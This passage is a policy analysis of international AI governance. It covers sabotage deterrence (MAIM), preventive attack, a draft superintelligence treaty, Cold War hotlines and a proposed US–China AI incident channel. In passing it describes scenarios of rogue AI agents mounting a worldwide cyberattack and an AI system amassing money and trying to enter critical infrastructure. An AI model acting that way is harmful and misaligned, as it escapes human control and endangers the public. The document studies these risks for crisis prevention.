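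A government also has to find out who is responsible. In one scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They saw proper attribution as a key requirement for any international response. Asking the other government privately is an easy first step, because it may know whether its company, its army or nobody gave the order.

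### Syria and the cost of an unclear threat

In August 2012 Barack Obama said that his red line in Syria was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his calculus. He did not specify how many weapons would cross the line or what he would do in response. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and it responded by promising more support to the rebels.

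On August 21, 2013, Syrian government forces attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with sarin, a nerve agent. The US government put the death toll at 1,429. Obama prepared air strikes, then decided to ask Congress first, and Congress looked likely to refuse. In September, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams oversaw their removal and destruction.

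Two of Obama's former defense secretaries, Leon Panetta and Chuck Hagel, said the episode damaged American credibility. Some critics also blamed it for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Obama answered that Vladimir Putin had invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and nobody doubted his willingness to fight.

Researchers disagree about whether backing down damages a country's credibility. Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat's credibility by the opponent's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Neither study shows how much credibility the United States lost over Syria, and the claim about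 Crimea looks especially weak.

The damage to the red line itself is clearer. Syria used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, so it had either hidden part of its stock or made more. Three days later, Donald Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles, but Syria carried out another chemical attack the following year. The 2013 deal removed far more chemical weapons than air strikes could have destroyed, but it did not stop the Syrian government from using chemical weapons.

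Doubt about the response reduces C in the detection formula. If a violator expects the penalty to be imposed only one time in three, a C of 30 falls to 10, and the chance of detection must then exceed 50 percent instead of 25 to deter a violation worth 10. Governments would do better to promise a modest response that they will certainly carry out, such as suspending chip sales within ten days, than to hint at force.

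### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on the threat of sabotage, a much harsher response. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting it.

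*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this threat of sabotage mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a project, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil its training runs. It could then attack the data center's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Unlike sanctions, sabotage directly targets what a violator gains by crossing the red line, because a training run that keeps failing gives it nothing, even if it faces no other penalty.

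One objection is that the threat is hard to carry out. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attack shows that data centers are vulnerable, but it was far smaller than the one Mazarr considers, and Iran was responding to a military operation against it at the time.

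Knowing when to act is also difficult. Katzke and Futerman think China would probably notice that the United States was close to superintelligence, because it could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Those signs can show that a project is large, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it is two months or two years from success. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, may be "neither discrete nor observable". The same report nevertheless urges Washington to rehearse when and how it would intervene against a Chinese AGI project.

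Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point to a warning sign they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own in a fast loop. But METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign spy would usually have less information, and would have to persuade a president to risk a war based on it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the idea early on in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr quotes their conclusion that it could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that a state able to finish before its rival strikes would escape the threat, so it has reason to hurry. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that if the first state to finish wins everything, each will want to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the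 other does, which is the behavior a red line is supposed to prevent.

The comparison with the Cold War is also flawed because MAIM depends on striking first. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could still retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* responds to the charge that it calls for attacks on foreign AI facilities by saying that it describes a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone likes it, because states already have the means and motive for sabotage. It compares this with Cold War analysts, who could study mutual destruction without recommending nuclear war. On escalation, it recommends that states make the steps of the ladder clear in advance and build data centers away from cities. It also stresses that states can use cyberattacks before resorting to bombs.

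In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney usefully separates the prediction from the recommendation. The prediction is fairly persuasive for low-level sabotage. States already hack each other's companies, and it would be surprising if they left the most important AI projects alone. But sabotage may not deter anyone. A developer whose training run fails may blame a software bug, fix it and carry on, without ever noticing the threat. Sabotage obvious enough to be recognized as a threat is also much more likely to start a conflict.

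### When a preventive attack becomes tempting

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, offers a framework for judging what would make leaders attack a rival before it develops advanced AI. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country will keep its lead.

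A rough calculation shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, that this would do 100 units of harm, and that an attack has an 80 percent chance of preventing it. The attack would then prevent 40 units of harm on average. If the leader expects a war to do 30 units of harm, attacking looks better than waiting. If the rival has dispersed its data centers and the chance of success is only 40 percent, the attack would prevent 20 units and no longer looks worthwhile.

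RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* allows that a leader who is unsure what AGI would do might attack for fear of the worst, or might hold back because the danger is too vague to justify a war. In the simulated "Two Moonshots" scenario of RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who expected the first country to gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Participants also had to judge whether technical claims about AI capabilities were true, and a real government would face the same problem with much more at stake.

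Mazarr's alternative is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and stay near enough to the frontier that neither panics. Above all, he wants both countries to harden and disperse their data centers and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks. These preparations affect the same calculation by making an attack less likely to work and a rival's lead less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience and does not try to limit the pace of AI progress.

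This approach is much less likely to start a war than MAIM, but it depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He accepts that a single clear threshold could change his assessment. Dispersing data centers also makes them harder for inspectors to monitor, so governments may have to give up some protection against attack to make verification easier.

### A treaty with inspectors

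The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to proceed safely.

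The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
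| Research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |
| Running existing AI models | Allowed |

The treaty's upper limit is low enough that nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The limit is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

To verify compliance, states would report their chips, spies and police would look for unreported ones, and inspectors would monitor how owners used their chips. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research ban. If a country continued prohibited work, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt its project.

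The final step is therefore much the same as in MAIM, but before reaching it, states under the treaty would have inspectors in the data centers, a numerical limit that defines a breach, and several milder responses to try. These make a mistaken attack less likely. The treaty would also cover countries outside the main rivalry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

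The 16-chip limit lets a small company keep a few chips without alarming anyone, because 16 chips running at 10^15 operations a second each would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. But a hundred such clusters, costing roughly $50 million, would need only a week if they worked together perfectly, or ten weeks at a tenth of that efficiency. A state could easily afford this, and inspectors would have to find a hundred rooms instead of one large building.

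Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If they made training three times as efficient every year, then after two years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 today. The coalition would have to keep lowering the threshold or stop the research that improves algorithms, and the draft tries to stop that research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also see some risk that governments would use the new powers for authoritarian ends, though they consider this risk smaller than on the current path. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

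Others doubt that a long halt would be stable. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate. On that view, a treaty lasting decades would prolong the danger. This is a strong objection to a halt without inspections, but good inspections would remove much of the ambiguity.

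Whether the treaty could deter cheating depends heavily on what leaders believe about superintelligence. Those who share MIRI's view would think a secret superintelligence project would probably kill them, so their gain from cheating (G) would be small or negative and moderate inspections would be enough to deter them. A leader who expects to control the system might think the project worth almost any risk. One such leader is enough to break the agreement, so inspectors have to plan for that case.

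The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people can develop a better algorithm without a large data center. The treaty also lets everyone keep running existing models. The halt was meant to begin before AI could automate AI research, but by late 2026 AI systems were already doing a growing share of that research at the leading companies. An inspector could confirm that a data center was running only an approved model and still not know that the model was being used to develop its successor.

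## What earlier hotlines and incident agreements show

A private query, the mildest response to a suspected breach, works only if somebody in the other capital answers it. Governments have been building channels for such messages since 1963, and they have also promised to warn each other about reactor accidents and epidemics. These are the main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What prompted it | Who answers | What it carries | How often it is tested |
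|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington link, 1963 | Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis | Military operators in Washington, civilians in Moscow | Written messages between leaders | Hourly |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Collisions between warships | Naval attachés and staff officers | Protests and explanations | Yearly review meeting |
| US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | War scares in 1983 | Duty officers, day and night | Treaty notifications and a few special messages | Every two hours |
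| US–China leaders' line, 1998 | A thaw after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 | Leaders' offices | Calls between presidents | No public schedule |
| US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | A 1994 encounter between an American carrier group and a Chinese submarine | Military officers | Talks about safety at sea and in the air | Yearly meetings, unless one side cancels |
| US–China Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | The Hainan collision of 2001 | Defense ministries | Calls between defense officials | No public schedule |
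| Convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | Chernobyl | National contact points and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Facts about a radioactive release | Regular IAEA drills |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | The SARS epidemic of 2003 | National contact points and the World Health Organization (WHO) | Reports of dangerous outbreaks | Drills in some regions |

### The Moscow–Washington link

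During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the ambassador as recalling that his staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to Western Union. Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had suggested a direct line in 1958, but the two governments did not sign an agreement until June 1963, eight months after the crisis.

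The Moscow-Washington hotline, popularly imagined as a red telephone, was a pair of teleprinters on which each side wrote in its own language. Its designers feared that a telephone would encourage hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the link requires each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but does not require the leader to reply.

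The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. Neither side had used it during the three weeks of rising tension before the war, when it might have done more good.

On June 6 the link carried messages faster than the Soviet government could respond to them. Johnson had suggested a ceasefire with an Israeli withdrawal, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador at the UN agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later said that Washington would probably have accepted the withdrawal too. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he attributed the Soviet loss to "a communications problem".

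Two days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. American aircraft flew toward the scene, and the Soviet Union could easily have taken them for an intervention in the war. Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Thompson thought this was exactly the right use of the link.

On June 10, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its attack on Syria within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included those words. Johnson sent a calm reply but also ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The tension eased after about three hours, when Israel, having captured the Golan Heights, accepted a ceasefire.

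Later presidents made threats over the link too. Henry Kissinger wrote that he used it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used it to send his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### Two navies that kept meeting

In the 1960s the Soviet navy began sending ships to the same trouble spots as the American navy, and their crews harassed each other. After serious collisions, naval officers negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions. Among other things, it forbids simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's vessels. It does not cover encounters between submarines. Either navy can protest through the other's attaché, and delegations meet every year to review the complaints.

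In 1973, the American and Soviet navies met in Washington for the first review of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and the American admiral joked that his side had not finished searching it. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that his Soviet counterpart spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest the American was. The meeting led to a protocol extending the agreement to merchant ships, and the number of incidents fell substantially over the first decade.

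In 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, US Navy leaders considered postponing the regular IncSea review scheduled for May. The United States had counted eight Soviet violations in April against a single ship, the USS *Harlan County*. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed to deal with violations. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the delegation went to Moscow but refused the lavish outings, while the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

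A harder test of the Incidents at Sea Agreement came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets that "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the interference stopped.

The agreement did not eliminate dangerous encounters. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable American incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, *Incidents at Sea*.

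### The centers with routine traffic

US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner led a working group that proposed joint US-Soviet crisis centers in 1983. That autumn, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles, and Soviet commanders thought a NATO exercise might be preparation for an attack. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that opened in 1988 had a narrower role than the senators wanted. Moscow insisted that they handle only nuclear matters, and they mainly passed on notifications that arms control treaties required, such as warnings of missile launches.

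The American center is in the State Department, and its Russian counterpart is in the defense ministry. The agreement requires the American side to have a Russian-speaking officer on duty at all times, according to the center's description of its watch. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the American center sent and received roughly 5,000 notifications with all its partners in 2022, of which only 12 were service or miscellaneous messages.

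After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States raised its forces' alert level, and the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down. The State Department's center sent Russia a special message about the alert that added, "This is not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a scare in January 1995. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar, and Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian center would have delivered the notice to the right people. In *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), Sokov, Shah and colleagues treat the episode as less dangerous, because the Russian system resolved it quickly without contacting Washington.

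In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian strategic weapons. Officials then expected Russian messages to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023). But both sides kept staffing and testing the line, and in November 2024 Russia used it to announce the launch of the new missile it fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The treaty expired in February 2026.

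### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States also proposed a risk reduction center to China, but Beijing showed no interest. The channels the two countries did set up have a much worse record. Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, which makes it a way to schedule a conversation but nearly useless in an emergency.

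| Year | What happened | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Left calls on the leaders' line unanswered; Jiang Zemin spoke to Bill Clinton a week later |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot | Left calls unanswered and held the American crew of 24 for 11 days |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | Canceled the maritime talks and other military meetings; left the Defense Telephone Link dormant |
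| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon over its coast | Declined a call from the US defense secretary |

The 1998 maritime agreement only committed the two militaries to consult. Unlike the Incidents at Sea agreement, it set no rules of conduct for the talks to enforce. The two defense ministries added voluntary rules for encounters in 2014. The talks resumed in 2024.

China does use these channels at other times. In October 2020, American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his counterpart that none was coming. In September 2024 China gave the United States advance notice of an intercontinental missile test, and Washington did the same for its own test several weeks later.

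One explanation for the silences is that Chinese officials may not dare to pick up the phone until their leaders have settled on a position, because, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe it, the government is unused to routine communication without constant supervision from above. That delay could explain the first hours after the Hainan collision, but not a week of silence in 1999 or months of canceled talks in 2022.

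A better explanation for the long silences is that Beijing uses them to show anger. In all four cases it believed the United States had wronged it, but it had no such grievance in 2020 or 2024. An accident caused by an American AI company could easily produce the same reaction.

### The Chinese objection

Chinese officials distrust crisis channels in general because they think countries should avoid causing crises in the first place. American officials often summarize this view as a refusal to give seat belts to speeders. In a 2023 paper for a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, China put "crisis prevention over crisis control" and accused unnamed countries of hypocrisy for creating crises while calling for measures to reduce risk. That June, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, said foreign warships and aircraft should avoid accidents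 by staying away from Chinese waters.

If a hotline makes a collision less likely to end in war, the United States may feel freer to send patrols close to China, which could lead to more collisions. This argument is logically sound, but the effect would have to be large to increase the total danger. If a hotline halved the chance that a collision leads to fighting, American patrols would have to more than double. The United States also kept flying near the Chinese coast after its calls went unanswered in 2001, so an unreliable hotline has not been much of a deterrent.

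China may have a stronger reason than the Soviet Union did to avoid detailed rules. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that the American and Chinese interpretations of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. If China agreed on how American ships should behave near its coast, it might seem to accept that they are allowed to be there. The Soviet Union did not have this problem, because its own navy wanted the same freedom to sail anywhere.

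McGuire adds in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, and that leading Chinese strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, wants tighter export controls on China, and this account of Chinese motives supports that case. But China has agreed to hotlines with Russia, South Korea, India, Vietnam, Japan and the Philippines, so it does not reject them in principle.

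The Soviet Union also wanted agreement on general principles before practical measures. Sokov and colleagues suggest that vague American promises about conduct in the early 1970s can be seen as concessions made to get more useful agreements, and that a similar exchange might work with China.

### Reactors and epidemics

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government admitted it two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. A country that has an accident must immediately notify the IAEA and any state that may be affected. It must tell them when, where and how the accident happened, and then supply details such as the amount of radiation released and the weather. The duty applies only if the release crosses a border and could affect another state's radiological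 safety. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

Japan notified the IAEA after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the agency's director general flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for better information. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the ruthenium had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. The amounts reaching other countries were low, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report.

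The International Health Regulations leave less room for that argument. A government must report even one case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For anything else, it answers four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
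4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The government must notify the WHO if two of the answers are yes. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. The WHO can also act on news reports or tips, and the government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

At the end of 2019, this system worked, but late. On December 31 the WHO's office in China found a public notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. On January 1 the WHO asked Beijing for information, which it received on January 3. The disease was not on the list of four, so someone had to judge whether to report it, but an unexplained pneumonia that put people in hospital clearly met the first two tests.

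South Africa did much better in November 2021, when it promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The WHO can't fine a government for not reporting an outbreak, so a country that expects such bans has good reason to delay its report.

Both systems handle ordinary events better than embarrassing ones. One advantage they have over a hotline is that outsiders can often discover the event. Swedish instruments and a notice on a Chinese website limited how long a government could keep quiet. Outsiders have few comparable ways to detect an accident inside an AI company.

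### What the channels in regular use have in common

The clearest comparison comes from 2022, because it involves the same two countries during the same war. Sokov and colleagues report that Russia's defense ministry refused to take calls from the Pentagon for several months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Yet Russia sent 891 New START notifications that year through the risk reduction centers. A minister makes a political gesture by taking a call. Officers send notifications on forms that both sides agreed on years ago, so they make no such gesture and don't need senior approval for each message.

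Routine traffic also means that the equipment works and that the people at each end know what a normal message looks like. But it depends on the two sides having regular information to exchange. After Russia suspended New START, the officers had much less to send over their line, although it remained open.

One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the Incidents at Sea meetings because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. Technical staff on both sides therefore had their own reasons to protect the agreement when relations between their governments were bad. The narrow subject also let them discuss a ship's conduct without discussing Afghanistan.

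Narrow scope and professional staff are not enough to protect talks from politics. The US–China maritime talks had both, and Beijing canceled them over a politician's visit to Taiwan. Leaders have to be willing to keep such talks separate from political disputes, and Chinese leaders evidently saw more benefit in canceling these than in holding them. The Soviet and American navies also had comparable reach and a shared fear of accidents, which may explain their success as much as the agreement's design does. There are too few cases to fully separate the two explanations.

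The 1967 ceasefire and the Norwegian rocket suggest that messages must also move quickly inside each government, because a fast international line achieves little if the message is then held up in the wrong ministry.

### Whether hotlines prevent escalation

Simon and Simon count 11 known Cold War episodes in which one of the superpowers used the Moscow–Washington link, and none led to war between them. This is only weak evidence that the link helped. Suppose each crisis had a 5 percent chance of escalating to war without a hotline. If the hotline made no difference, there was a 57 percent chance that all 11 crises would pass without war. If it halved the risk, that chance was 76 percent. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should end up only 57 percent confident that the hotline halved the risk.

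The countries that build hotlines also differ from those that do not. Sokov and colleagues attribute the US–Soviet measures to a shared fear of nuclear war and rough parity in strategic weapons, both of which would have encouraged restraint anyway. The number of hotlines isn't good evidence that they work either, since governments may want them for other reasons. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have increasingly valued them for prestige.

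Several crises ended peacefully without a call. None of the four cases in which China stayed silent led to fighting. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and, according to Sokov and colleagues, did not call to explain, although the two countries have several hotlines. Pakistan did not retaliate. These cases suggest that restraint can be enough to avoid fighting, but not how close the countries came to escalation.

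Gottemoeller and Zhukov favor more risk reduction centers but concede that there is "little public evidence" that the existing ones prevented an accidental war. The messages about the *Liberty* and the September 11 alert each gave the other side a fact it needed to interpret what it could see, at a moment when neither government wanted to fight. They support the more modest claim that a hotline is most likely to help in that situation. It can do much less when one side wants to make a threat, as Kosygin did two days after the *Liberty* exchange.

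The best evidence concerns the Incidents at Sea agreement. Incidents fell during the 1970s, which could partly reflect better relations between the superpowers. But relations were terrible in 1983, when Soviet ships stopped harassing the search for the airliner after an American protest. That year the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that other kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the annual meetings, and that after Soviet complaints, American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. In these ways, both navies removed some of the encounters that might have forced their leaders to use the hotline.

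## Designing a crisis channel for AI incidents

When American and Soviet officers wrote the Incidents at Sea rules, both navies had seen the kind of collisions they wanted to prevent. Two governments may be able to observe much less of an AI incident. One may see only strange traffic on its networks, while a company in the other country has the facts that explain it. An AI crisis channel exists mainly to get those facts to the government that needs them in time, and a designer can judge each choice by whether it helps do that faster.

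### What the channel is for

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes continuously exchanging safety knowledge from formally notifying a government body after an incident, and treats the response as a further step. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, use the same distinction in their 2026 proposal for a US–China channel, taking it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

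Their channel centers on incident notification, meaning a message that tells another state that a serious AI event has happened or is under way. Taking part would be voluntary. Civilian agencies would run the channel, and messages would contain only technical facts, with no accusations, intelligence or debate about AI policy. A framework with three tiers would settle when the governments use the channel and how it works in each case. Tiers that follow the Forum's distinction might look like this:

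| Tier | When the governments use it | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | On a regular schedule | Lessons from public incidents, testing methods, names of duty officers |
| Notification | An incident may affect the other country | A short form with the known facts |
| Response | The incident is continuing and one side needs help | Server addresses to block, calls between engineers |

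The regular exchanges matter because the older lines that survived periods of poor relations were mostly those that carried routine traffic. They can start small. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Neither side would lose anything by sharing these, but it would give them no practice at the harder task of admitting to an incident that nobody else has noticed.

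A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing forum that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The proposal adapts the forum's format from the 1998 US–China maritime agreement. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. The two governments would introduce the forum in phases.

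The forum and the notification line depend on each other, because duty officers can't use definitions that nobody has written. Godek and Elmgren argue that dialogues like the forum last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Karson and Koh would place the channel within the government dialogue or alongside it. Alongside looks safer, because when Beijing canceled the maritime talks in 2022, a notification line that belonged to the same body could have been canceled too.

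Neither proposal limits what anyone may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, likewise classes the channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September as a confidence-building measure, not arms control. The lack of limits wins support from people who would oppose a treaty. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, for example, warns against drifting toward enforceable limits on AI but accepts crisis channels between the two countries.

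### Which countries take part

Karson and Koh want the channel to have only two members, the United States and China. Those countries lead in frontier AI, and each additional government would bring its own agenda and more officials to consult. Karson and Koh leave room to add others later.

A crisis channel between two countries is less useful when the incident starts in a third. Ruhl imagines a leading laboratory in a third country whose AI system begins to accumulate money on the world's stock markets and tries to get into critical infrastructure. The United States and China could talk within minutes, but neither government would have the facts.

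CATALINK, a project that the Institute for Security and Technology started in 2019, would give nuclear-armed states a multilateral backup to their existing lines. Technology for Global Security and Nautilus Institute (2024) divide it into two components, a user device called the Puck and a network called ROCCS. The network would be a mesh, in which many small wireless devices pass a message from one to the next and route it around any device that fails. Steins (2025) writes in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* that emergency workers in lower Manhattan relied on mesh networks after the September 11 attacks disabled the main communications there.

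A shared network also needs far fewer connections than separate bilateral lines. Linking each of the nine nuclear-armed states directly to every other would take 36 lines (9 × 8 / 2). The institute and the European Leadership Network said in a joint statement that CATALINK was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, although Steins still lists network design among the remaining tasks.

CATALINK addresses a danger that is unusually relevant to AI, though it would not fix the best-known US–China failures, in which the telephone worked but nobody answered. Agents that spread through commercial networks could disable the ordinary channel just when the governments need it. If two lines fail independently and each is down 5 percent of the time, both are down only 0.25 percent of the time. Lines that run the same software do not fail independently, because one attack can disable both. A two-country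 channel should therefore have a second route that shares no equipment or supplier with the first.

### A new line or an old one

The simplest option is to agree that existing crisis lines can be used for AI incidents. In 2024, Ruhl was open to this or a dedicated line. His model is the US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which committed the two countries to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to warn of some missile launches. Under an AI version, countries could also notify each other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The US government would need to know about training runs to give notice of them, and Ruhl was relying on a reporting requirement in an executive order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

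Existing crisis lines reach people with authority, and using them for AI incidents might build the habit of using them. But the people at each end are not AI specialists, and the defense ministries' line needs 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh want a new line for both reasons. Technical staff could send the first notice on the new line, and leaders could use their existing line if the incident starts to look like an attack.

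### Who answers

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI. The State Department already runs the nuclear risk reduction center, and CAISI knows the developers and tests their models. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has technical staff. The Cyberspace Administration is both a party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh suggest that it take part in its state capacity.

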